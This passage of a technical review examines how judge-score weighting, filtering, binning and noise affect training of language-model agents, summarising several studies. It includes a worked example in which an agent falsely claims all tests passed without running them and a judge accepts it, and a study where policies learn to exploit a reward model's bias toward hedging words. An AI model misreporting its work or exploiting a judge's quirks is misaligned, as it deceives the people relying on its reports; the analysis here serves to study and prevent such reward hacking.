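The simplest remedy is to cap the weights, for example so that no trajectory weighs more than one with a score of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, this cap reduces the advantage of the noisy group from a factor of 7.4 to 1.15. If every trajectory has noise with $\sigma = 1$, the cap raises the effective share from 0.03% to 44%. It also makes the weighting much less selective, so mean quality drops from 2 to 0.69, which is still slightly higher than the 0.63 from a threshold that keeps 44% of the data.

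*Linear weighting* uses the score itself as the weight. If the errors in a trajectory's score average zero, they don't change its weight on average, so trajectories with noisier scores gain no advantage. This holds only while the scores stay positive and away from the ends of the scale. *OS-Genesis* effectively uses linear weighting, since it samples trajectories in proportion to their ratings.

Linear weights depend on where the scale starts. If a lenient judge scores every attempt between 8 and 10, the best attempt gets only 1.25 times the weight of the worst. With exponential weights, adding the same amount to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the relative weights stay the same. However, stretching the scale still changes the relative weights.

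*Rank weights* depend only on the order of the scores, so neither change affects them. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the date-parser attempts get 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7% of the total. One freak score can't dominate the training. But the weights of the attempts at 0.80 and 0.78 differ by as much as those of the attempts at 0.40 and 0.10, so small errors matter more when scores are close together. Best-of-N selection is a steep form of rank weighting, with weight $N u^{N-1}$ for an attempt at percentile $u$.

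Weights that depend on the policy's own probabilities need an additional safeguard. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu et al.) examines a method that weights each token by the probability the policy already gives it. With this weighting, the policy drifts steadily and training becomes unstable. A light KL penalty corrects both problems.

### Negative weights

Subtracting a baseline from linear weights makes some of them negative. The five date-parser scores average 0.606, so the weights become 0.344, 0.194, 0.174, −0.206 and −0.506. Training pushes the policy away from the two worst attempts, which positive weights can't do.

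The last attempt contributes $+0.506 \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ to the loss. Each tenfold drop in its probability lowers the loss by another 1.17, so training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making an already rare attempt rarer. This problem corrects itself when attempts are sampled from the current policy, because a rare attempt hardly ever appears in the next batch, but in a fixed dataset the same attempt appears on every pass.

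Le Roux and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model using school mathematics problems. They sampled 16 solutions per problem, gave correct ones a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and trained on the fixed set. With plain negative weights, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs contained no readable answer.

Their method, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR), leaves the positive weights alone and multiplies each negative weight by

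$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)},\, 1\right)$$

When a wrong solution is ten times less likely under the policy than it was in the data, training pushes its probability down a tenth as strongly. This limits how much training can gain by suppressing failures. TOPR stayed stable and reached substantially higher accuracy than training on the correct solutions alone.

Reinforcement learning normally subtracts a baseline from the reward to reduce random variation in the gradient. Le Roux's group proved that, on fixed data, a positive baseline also pushes the policy away from the one that generated the data, while a negative baseline pulls it closer. The baseline also changes the relative weight of successes and failures. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline of $c$, successes get a weight of $1 - c$ and failures $-(1 + c)$, so a baseline of −1 removes the failures.

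Accuracy peaked when successes supplied about 10–20% of the total absolute weight. In a dataset where half the solutions are correct, a 15% share requires a baseline of 0.7, although the average reward is 0. Failures then get more than five times the weight of successes.

An answer key supplied these rewards, so the experiments don't test a noisy judge. When a judge wrongly rejects a good trajectory, filtering does little harm because it only discards the trajectory, but negative weights train the policy to avoid what that trajectory did. With 80–90% of the weight on rejected attempts, a judge that often rejects good work could do more damage than one that accepts bad work.

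### Weighting against filtering in experiments

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compares weighting with filtering, using scores from a language-model judge. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted each task three times, answering questions in three-turn conversations, and GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained the model offline on either the highest-scoring conversations with equal weights, conversations weighted by score, or conversations weighted by standardised score. A standardised score is the score minus the task's mean, divided by the task's standard deviation, so some weights are negative.

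| Benchmark | Filtered | Weighted by score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, with written reasoning | 69.9% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| OpenBookQA, with written reasoning | 65.5% | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| SciQA, with written reasoning | 81.9% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| CoSQL, with written reasoning | 61.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| MathDial, with written reasoning | 4.7% | 8.7% | 19.3% |
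| ARC, answer only | 79.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| MMLU, answer only | 68.4% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| OpenBookQA, answer only | 75.1% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

Weighting by score beat filtering by about 10 points on three of the benchmarks with written reasoning. The answer-only results are close to ties. Most standard errors are between 2 and 4 points.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to the information lost by thresholding. That may be right, but they didn't train a model on all the conversations with equal weights. If most scores fall between 5 and 10, most of the weights differ by at most a factor of two, and the method is close to SFT on all the conversations. The gains could then come mainly from using a wider range of conversations rather than from weighting them.

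Standardising can also amplify noise in the judge's scores. Three attempts that score 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 get standardised scores of −1, 0 and 1, the same as attempts that score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Differences that are probably noise then affect the policy as much as large ones. The method still worked well here, and training for a single pass over the data limited how far the negative weights could push the policy.

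The judge was unreliable on at least one benchmark. On MathDial, GPT-4o gave the filtered model a higher average score than the standardised model (2.46 against 1.88), although the filtered model was right a quarter as often.

In an older comparison by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, exponential weighting did worse than filtering. GPT-4 rated the starting chat model's answers at 6.45 out of 10 on average. Further training on filtered responses lowered this to 6.05, and exponential weighting lowered it to 5.62. But they set $\beta$ to 5 on standardised scores, most of which lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights fell between about 0.6 and 1.65. For normally distributed scores, the effective sample would be 96% of the data. The training pool included responses that human raters had rejected in favour of others, and with near-equal weights the model learns to imitate those almost as strongly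 as the good ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about weights that vary more sharply with score.

Qin and Springenberg tested their graded weights on simulated robots with exact rewards. Filtering kept the top 10% of trajectories, and quality sampling counted those above the 95th percentile twice and those above the 98th three times. On data of mixed quality, quality sampling scored 4 to 7 points higher than plain filtering on all three walking robots. On data from expert policies, where every trajectory is about equally good and graded weights can't help much, it made no difference or lowered the score slightly. This contradicts the paper's statement that quality sampling beat plain filtering on every task.

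In the simulated kitchen, a policy fine-tuned on the top 5% of trajectories scored 45.6. Quality sampling raised this to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. A policy trained on all the successful demonstrations scored 62.5, so the two methods together recovered most of what the strict filter had lost.

A Stanford student course project that has not been peer-reviewed tried continuous weighting and thresholding on human demonstrations for a simulated robot arm. Continuous weights alone raised the success rate from about 16% to 18%, and adding a moderate threshold raised it to 24%. The students credited most of the gain to the threshold.

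## When are quality bins better than continuous scores?

Quality bins are better than continuous scores when attempts fall into a few groups, each of roughly uniform quality, and the bin edges lie between the groups. Score differences within a group are then mostly error, and binning removes them. If quality varies smoothly, bins lose information and make weights jump at the edges. The supporting experiments come from reinforcement learning on short answers and from robot control. They don't test bins on a fixed set of agent trajectories scored by a prompted judge.

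Developers use bins in three ways. A bin can set a trajectory's weight in SFT, as in the three-bin example for the date parser. It can be a label included in the policy's input during training, so that the developer can later ask for the top grade. It can also replace the raw score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### What a bin erases and what it magnifies

Suppose half of all attempts are good and score 1 on average, the other half are bad and score 0 on average, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attempt with score $s$ is good:

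$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - 0.5)/0.2^2}}$$

An attempt that scores 0.80 has a 99.9% chance of being good, and one that scores 0.95 is almost certain to be good. Proportional weighting gives the second attempt 19% more weight even though it is barely more likely to be good, while putting both in the same bin gives them equal weight. Binning does worse near the middle, where a threshold at 0.5 gives attempts that score 0.49 and 0.51 weights of 0 and 1, even though their chances of being good are 44% and 56%.

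With the idealised judge from the earlier sections and normally distributed true quality, expected quality rises linearly with the score. No score is therefore a natural place for a bin edge, and bins can only approximate a smooth weight.

Bins approximate smooth weights fairly well. With equal amounts of signal and noise in the scores and an effective sample size of 13.5% of the data, a plain threshold gives a mean true quality of 1.14, and weights that rise smoothly above a cutoff give 1.22. Bins with a weight of 0 below a score of 1.41, 1 from 1.41 to 2.26, and 2.3 above 2.26 give about 1.19. Two grades of accepted trajectories therefore recover more than half of the gain that smooth weights have over a plain threshold. A top bin also caps the weight of an overrated trajectory, which exponential weights don't do.

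A judge that rates trajectories from 1 to 5, like the one in *OS-Genesis*, already sorts them into five bins. The developer can merge these bins, but splitting them requires a finer score from the judge.

### Grades as instructions to the policy

Labelling examples with a grade is older than most work on language-model agents. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used it to make GPT-2 write less toxic text. The model continued 85,000 prompts, and a commercial classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. *Quark* sorted the continuations into five equal bins and put a token naming the bin in front of each example. The model then trained on all five bins, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In the next round, it wrote new continuations from prompts marked with the top bin's token, and *Quark* sorted the enlarged pool again.

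If a policy fitted the labelled data perfectly, prompting it with the top grade would produce the same behaviour as threshold filtering at that bin's lower edge, including behaviour learned from false positives. Binning may still have an advantage because the policy also learns from the other bins, which train the same parameters.

Lu and colleagues measured this by training on the top bin alone. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the text became much worse. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, rose from 12.7 to 21.9. The number of distinct word pairs relative to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted the small top bin. Using more bins also lowered toxicity, because a narrower top bin has a higher average score, but it made the text slightly less fluent.

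Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), applies the same idea to pretraining. The model learns to imitate internet text conditioned on a score for how well the text fits human preferences. Korbak reports that this conditional training gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining objectives he tried.

Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) directly compared different numbers of bins in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*. They trained robot policies on successful runs labelled by speed, smoothness or another measurable quality. In each round, they ran the policy for 300 new attempts, requesting the top bin each time. They then added the successful attempts to the dataset, recomputed the bin edges and trained a new policy from scratch.

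The table gives the results after six rounds on a simulated manipulation task, where quality meant speed. The continuous versions received a number instead of a label, and the target stayed at a fixed percentile of the original demonstrations.

| Quality signal | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bins | 70.3% | 139 |
| 8 bins | 63.2% | 120 |
| 16 bins | 57.7% | 116 |
| 32 bins | 28.1% | 112 |
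| Continuous, 25th-percentile target | 55.0% | 246 |
| Continuous, 12.5th-percentile target | 67.0% | 209 |

Going from 4 bins to 32 made successful runs about a fifth faster but cut the success rate by more than half. The most likely reason for the drop is a lack of examples, since a quarter of the dataset carries the top label with 4 bins but only about 3% does with 32.

The comparison with continuous scores is less well controlled, because the program raised the top bin's standard every round as faster runs came in but left the continuous target fixed. Some of the difference in speed must come from the rising standard. A fairer test would reset the continuous target to the same percentile of the current dataset each round. Kang and colleagues accept this limitation and present four bins as a reliable default, without ruling out continuous conditioning.

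Judge error also didn't affect these results, because a simple rule counted the steps and only successful runs received a label. The study supports coarse labels as a way to give the policy more examples of each grade, but it can't show whether they also protect against noisy scores.

The experiments on physical robots support keeping lower-quality successes. On a conveyor task, the policy with speed labels picked up 13.0 cans per minute by the last round. A policy trained only on the fastest 20% of successful runs picked up 6.3, while one trained on the original demonstrations without labels picked up 8.2. But when Kang's group also added failed runs as low-quality data, performance got worse, so labeling a bad example doesn't always make it harmless.

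### Equally good answers with different scores

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for discrete rewards. Its argument is that reward models can give different scores to answers that deserve the same score, which it calls oversensitivity. For example, when a prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, gets −18.8.

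They assume that true quality comes in whole-number grades $u$, and they measure a reward $r$ in two ways. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

*Specificity* is the chance that two equally good answers score within the tolerance of each other:

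$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Ordinary reward model benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, because they test whether a model can pick the better of two answers and rarely include two equally good ones.

The main proof uses two grades, 0 and 1, and an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Bad answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so the raw score always ranks a good answer above a bad one. The difference between two such errors has a triangular distribution, which gives

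$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is 1 and specificity is 0. Raising the tolerance trades one for the other. Their average is

$$\frac{D(\epsilon) + \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \epsilon - \frac{3}{4}\epsilon^2$$

which peaks at $\epsilon = 2/3$ with a value of 5/6. Now replace the score with 1 if it exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every good answer gets 1 and every bad one gets 0, so both measures, and their average, equal 1.

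The thresholded score is computed from the raw score, so it adds no information. Its advantage comes from the developer's knowledge of where one grade ends and the next begins, and misplacing the threshold can remove that advantage entirely. Suppose the threshold is too high by a fraction $m$ of the distance between the two grades' average scores, and half of the equal-quality pairs are good and half are bad. The average of the two measures then falls to $1 - m + m^2/2$, which is below 5/6 once $m$ exceeds about 0.18.

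Real scores for good and bad answers also overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues repeat the proof with normally distributed errors and find that a midpoint threshold still has the higher average at every noise level and at every tolerance smaller than the gap between grades. But the advantage is only about 0.01 for some combinations of noise and tolerance. The table shows what a threshold does to pairs of one good and one bad answer when the grades' average scores differ by two standard deviations of the noise.

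| Reward | Good answer higher | Tied | Bad answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Midpoint threshold | 71% | 27% | 3% |

The threshold turns many correct comparisons into ties and removes about two thirds of the wrong ones. Whether that helps depends on how much a tie harms training compared with rewarding the worse answer.

Small score differences between equally good answers are especially harmful in GRPO, because it usually standardises rewards within each group. As with standardised weights in SFT, this can magnify differences that are only noise. If all the answers in a group fall into one bin, their rewards are identical and the group has no effect on the policy.

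### Clustering scores without knowing the grades

In practice nobody knows the midpoint, and it can differ between prompts. Viswanathan's group therefore cluster the scores of the answers sampled for each prompt. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The spread of the four scores estimates the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ of answer $i$. If $\mu_i$ is its estimated score and the errors are independent and normal, the chance that two scores lie within a tolerance $\Delta$ is

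$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm puts answers in one cluster only if this chance exceeds a minimum $p^*$ for every pair in the cluster. Each answer's reward is then the rank of its cluster.

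For the Skywork models, $\Delta$ is 10 and $p^*$ is 0.8. If each score has an uncertainty of 3, two answers that score 6 points apart have an 83% chance that their true scores are within the tolerance $\Delta$ of each other, so they can share a cluster. At 9 points apart, the chance is 59%, which is below $p^*$, so they can't share one.

Oddly, greater uncertainty makes answers harder to merge under this rule, because the algorithm requires confidence that their scores are close. If two answers have identical scores, each with an uncertainty of 10, they have only a 52% chance of lying within the tolerance, so they end up in different clusters. To merge scores that the judge can't tell apart, a developer would need a different test, such as whether the difference is large compared with its standard error.

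Viswanathan and colleagues tested the clusters on a part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several equally correct answers. The table shows the average of discriminative ability and specificity, in percent.

| Reward model | Raw score | Split at the median | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 |
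| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 |

Clustering has the best average for all four models, and the median split is worse than the raw score for all four. The median puts half of the answers in each bin no matter how many are correct, so it often puts equally good answers in different bins. Making rewards discrete therefore doesn't by itself improve results.

Clustering also has a drawback that doesn't show in the average. GRM's specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, but its discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. On the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one, GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3% and Skywork V1 from 99.0% to 74.5%. Much of this loss probably comes from ties between correct and wrong answers.

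It's unclear how much the dropout step contributes, because the paper doesn't compare it with a plain tolerance that merges all scores less than $\Delta$ apart. Varying the number of dropout runs from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, but that test is hard to interpret. The default setting for Skywork V1 scored 70.9 in it and 74.9 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. $\Delta$ and $p^*$ were chosen using 13 handwritten prompts with answers grouped by quality.

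### Do discrete rewards train better policies?

To see whether clustering keeps a policy from learning a judge's quirks, Viswanathan's group built a quirk into a reward model. They trained it on pairs of answers to prompts with checkable instructions. In 80% of the pairs, only the preferred answer followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a second reward model on a 90/10 mixture.

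Policies trained on the raw 80/20 reward got better at following instructions for a while, then got worse as they filled their answers with hedges. On a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, the answer from the policy trained on the raw reward drifted from "most likely a Casino" to a text with "possibly" in nearly every clause. The policy trained on clustered rewards settled on a plain answer with only a few hedges. Clustering kept task performance up while allowing a modest increase in hedging. Clipping the most extreme 20% of rewards worked well with the 90/10 mixture but failed badly with the 80/20 one.

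The result fits the theory, since a hedging bonus smaller than the tolerance usually adds no reward. But the bias planted in the experiment was small compared with the reward for correctness. A bias larger than the tolerance would still affect the grades after clustering, and even a small one can raise an answer by a full grade if the answer lies just below an edge.

The broader test used the four existing reward models with GRPO. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 60,000 prompts, half from real chats and half from math and instruction-following datasets. The four reward models, two KL penalty strengths and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons, each with three runs per method. Clustered rewards did better in 10 and showed no significant difference in 14. A difference counted as significant if it exceeded one standard deviation over three runs, which is a weak standard.

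The results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, show where the gains come from. The untrained model solves 47.2%.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw reward | Clustered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | Low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | Low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | Low | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | High | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
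| Skywork V2 | High | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | High | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | High | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering produced large gains only where training on raw rewards made the policy worse. In each of those cases, training on the clustered reward also left the policy below 47.2%. Clustering mostly limited the damage from a poor reward and changed little where the raw reward worked.

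The paper claims that clustering never made a policy significantly worse, but one result with clustering was 33.4 ± 28.3, an average drop of 18 points. The drop counts as insignificant only because one of the three runs collapsed, which made the spread very large. In that run, the policy answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question. The figures are consistent with two runs near 50% and one near zero. Raw rewards produced the same failure elsewhere, so clustering may not be the cause, but three runs are too few to show how often it happens.

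All of this evidence comes from training one base model with one algorithm on single answers instead of long trajectories. The clusters are meant to limit reward hacking, which is mainly a problem in online training, so they could help less with SFT on a fixed dataset.

### When ties slow learning

Coarse rewards also have a drawback in GRPO, where a group of attempts provides no learning signal if all its rewards are equal. With pass/fail rewards, if each attempt has a 90% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group pass 43% of the time.

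*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite of binning by adding random noise to discrete rewards. The rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether an answer was correct. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.03, and was added before GRPO standardised each group's rewards. Policies trained with noise for about 1,000 steps matched or beat those trained with ordinary GRPO for 9,000. With equally long training, noise raised accuracy on MATH from 48.0% to 52.6%, and on school mathematics problems by 1.7 points.

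Noise of ±0.05 worked best, while ±0.01 helped only slightly and ±0.5 could hurt. When Wei and colleagues used continuous scores from a reward model instead of rule-based rewards, adding noise made no visible difference.

They argue that noise keeps the gradient from vanishing when rewards are tied. But if eight answers all have a reward of 1, the standardisation step divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales even tiny noise up to a standard deviation of 1 and pushes the policy strongly in a random direction. These pushes average out over many groups, and they may help the policy explore. Because of the rescaling, however, the amount of noise should hardly matter in tied groups, which doesn't fit well with the difference in results between ±0.01 and ±0.05.

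Another reason for caution is that the main results use a Qwen model, and earlier research found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models. Wei's group knew this and also tested Llama and Mistral models, which improved on school mathematics too.

*ReDit* and *Discretizing Reward Models* deal with different kinds of variation, which is why their advice seems contradictory. The noise in *ReDit* is new each time and unrelated to the answer, so the policy can't learn to exploit it. A reward model's bias toward hedging or famous tennis players consistently raises the scores of answers with those features, so the policy can learn to exploit it. Viswanathan and colleagues similarly dispute the view that a good reward needs high variance, arguing that variation helps between answers of different quality but hurts between equally good ones.

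In GRPO, converting a judge's scores to pass or fail may remove too much signal. Adding another grade restores some of that signal if it separates attempts that would otherwise tie and the separation reflects their quality. Ties do no harm in SFT, because trajectories in the same bin still train the policy, with equal weight.

### Choosing the number of bins and their edges

A developer can start by having the judge grade a sample of trajectories twice. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, gives the noise $\sigma_e$ of a single grading. If $f(e)$ is the density of scores near an edge $e$ (the share of trajectories per unit of score), the share of trajectories that land on different sides of the edge in two gradings is roughly

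$$1.13\, \sigma_e\, f(e)$$

The formula holds as long as the density is fairly even within a few $\sigma_e$ of the edge. It implies that edges are better placed where few scores lie.

For the date parser, suppose $\sigma_e$ is 0.04 and each of the five scores is the judge's average for that attempt. An edge at 0.79 lies between the attempts at 0.80 and 0.78, and each of them has a 40% chance of landing on the wrong side if the judge grades it again. An edge at 0.59 is almost five standard deviations from the nearest scores, 0.78 and 0.40, so neither attempt is likely to cross it. An edge at 0.25 would separate the attempts at 0.40 and 0.10 about as safely. Using the edges at 0.59 and 0.25 gives three grades, with the three best attempts in the top one.

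Larger datasets often have no such gaps. The next table assumes normally distributed scores, grading noise one fifth as large as the spread of the scores, and bins with equal numbers of trajectories. Each trajectory's new value is the average score in its bin. The second column gives the share of the scores' variance that remains after binning, and the last gives the correlation between the new values from two gradings.

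| Bins | Variance kept | Trajectories that change bin | Correlation between gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 79% | 16% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 86% | 23% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 96% | 51% | 0.94 |
| Raw scores | 100% | – | 0.96 |

With fewer bins, fewer trajectories change grade when rescored, but each change is larger. The size of the changes matters more here, so coarse bins are less repeatable than the raw scores. Without gaps between groups, binning doesn't reduce grading noise, and a developer who wants steady weights should keep the score continuous or use at least four or five bins. Two or three bins are justified only if there is evidence that quality comes in two or three grades.

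Repeated grading can't provide that evidence, because it misses errors that the judge makes the same way each time. In *OSReward*, a second grading changed 6–9% of verdicts, while some of the judges were wrong on 20–30% of attempts. Bins sized only to the variation between gradings would be too narrow for such a judge. A better measure is the spread of score differences within pairs of trajectories that people consider equally good. This spread includes both random and repeated errors, and a bin should be wide enough to hold most of it. If the spread is as large as the score gap between good and bad trajectories, no choice of bin edges will separate the two groups cleanly.

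When bins serve as labels, the amount of data also limits the number of bins. With 2,000 trajectories, four equal bins leave 500 examples of the top grade, and 32 bins leave about 62. This matters less when bins are used for weights, since every bin contributes to the same loss.

Bin edges, like thresholds, can be fixed scores or percentiles. Percentile edges rise as the policy improves, as in the robot study, but some trajectories get the top grade even when every attempt failed. Clusters computed separately for each task have the same weakness, because the best cluster on an impossible task still ranks first. A developer can avoid this by requiring a minimum score for the top grade and checking a sample of trajectories near that minimum by hand.

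## How do the judge's errors reach the trained policy?

Random errors in a judge's scores usually slow a policy's improvement without reversing it. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because training makes the behaviour that triggers them more common. The two kinds can be hard to distinguish after one round of filtering, but over many rounds they lead to very different policies. Most of the experiments use online reinforcement learning on short answers, so they show what could happen to an agent trained on filtered trajectories, but not how often it does.

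### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a judge gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and its errors are random. A good attempt gets a 1 with probability $1-\text{FNR}$, and a bad one gets a 1 with probability FPR. The average reward for good attempts therefore exceeds the average for bad ones by

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and a judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.7.

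GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so anything that raises all rewards equally cancels out. This leaves only $J$, the rate at which the judge accepts good attempts minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If $J$ is positive, good attempts score above average and become more common. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse.

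Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the share $g$ of attempts that are good:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,g^2(1-g)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards, which GRPO divides by. Whenever $J$ is positive, $g$ eventually approaches 1, so noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. (A task that the policy never solves stays unsolved, because $g$ starts at zero.)

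Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. That is right when half the attempts are good, but the delay grows as the share of good attempts rises. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each, the equation implies that going from 50% good attempts to 90% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect judge, and going from 50% to 99% takes 4.9 times as long. If the training budget is fixed, this delay can easily lower the final score.

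The equation also implies that, for the same $J$, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do on hard tasks, where few attempts are good. Suppose two judges each have a $J$ of 0.5, but one makes only false positives and the other makes only false negatives. When 10% of attempts are good, the policy learns at 30% of full speed with the first judge and 69% with the second. When 90% are good, the two figures swap.

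To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and randomly flipped its test results. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at a $J$ of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. The difference between the two noisy results is small, but it is in the direction the equation predicts for a policy that fails most of its tasks.

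### Filtering again and again with the same judge

$J$ also governs filtered SFT. If the judge accepts a share $Z$ of all attempts, one round of filtering and perfect imitation changes the good share by

$$g' - g = \frac{J\,g(1-g)}{Z}$$

At equal $J$, a judge with a higher false-positive rate accepts more attempts, so $Z$ is larger and the policy gains less. Suppose 10% of attempts are good and $J$ is 0.3. A judge with a false-positive rate of 60% and a false-negative rate of 10% accepts 63% of attempts, and 14% of those are good. If the two rates are swapped, 31% of the accepted attempts are good, but only 13% of all attempts are left to train on.

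When the process is repeated, with each new policy producing the next batch, the judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones multiplies the odds of a good attempt by 4.5 each round. A policy that starts at 10% good attempts reaches 33% after one round, 69% after two and 91% after three, even though the judge still accepts one bad attempt in five.

This works because every bad attempt has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that 1% of attempts contain an exploit, a bad behaviour that the judge always accepts. For the date parser, the agent might claim that all tests passed when it ran none. Another 30% of attempts are good, and the other 69% are ordinary failures that pass 20% of the time.

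| Rounds | Good | Ordinary failures | Exploit | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 42% |
| 1 | 65% | 33% | 2% | 67% |
| 4 | 95% | under 1% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| 20 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| 32 | 51% | 0% | 49% | 95% |
| 50 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 99% |

The ratio of exploit attempts to good attempts grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, each round. Exploit attempts start out 30 times rarer than good ones and become equally common after about 32 rounds. The true success rate peaks at round 4 and then declines, while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising.

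The judge's average error rate would barely reveal the exploit, because the false-positive rate in the first batch is 21% with it and would be 20% without it. The long-run outcome depends on whether any bad behaviour passes more often than good work does. The false-negative rate therefore matters too, because it sets the exploit's advantage. The exploit would need about 340 rounds to become as common as good attempts if the judge rejected only 1% of good attempts, but only seven if it rejected 40%.

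If a developer filtered only once, the exploit would grow from 1% to 2.4% of attempts. No behaviour can grow by more than a factor of $1/Z$ in one round, where $Z$ is the fraction of attempts the filter keeps, so a lenient filter limits growth much more tightly than a strict one. If the filter keeps 2% of attempts, an exploit that starts at 1% can make up half of the training set after one round.

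### Experiments with random flips

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested whether it matters how random errors are grouped. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. They reversed 10% of the test results in different patterns during training, then measured the trained policy with correct tests. The table shows the results.

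| What each flip reversed | Best validation reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.891 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 |
| One result for one program | 0.854 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so every trained version improved a lot. Flips that affected a whole group did less harm than flips that affected individual programs, although most of these comparisons rest on two training runs each.

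Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of each program's advantage (its reward relative to the group) but not its size. If a share $p$ of groups is reversed, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, and $1-2p$ equals $J$. Flipping rewards individually gives the same average reward, but it changes the order of programs within a group, and standardisation then introduces errors into the other programs' advantages too.

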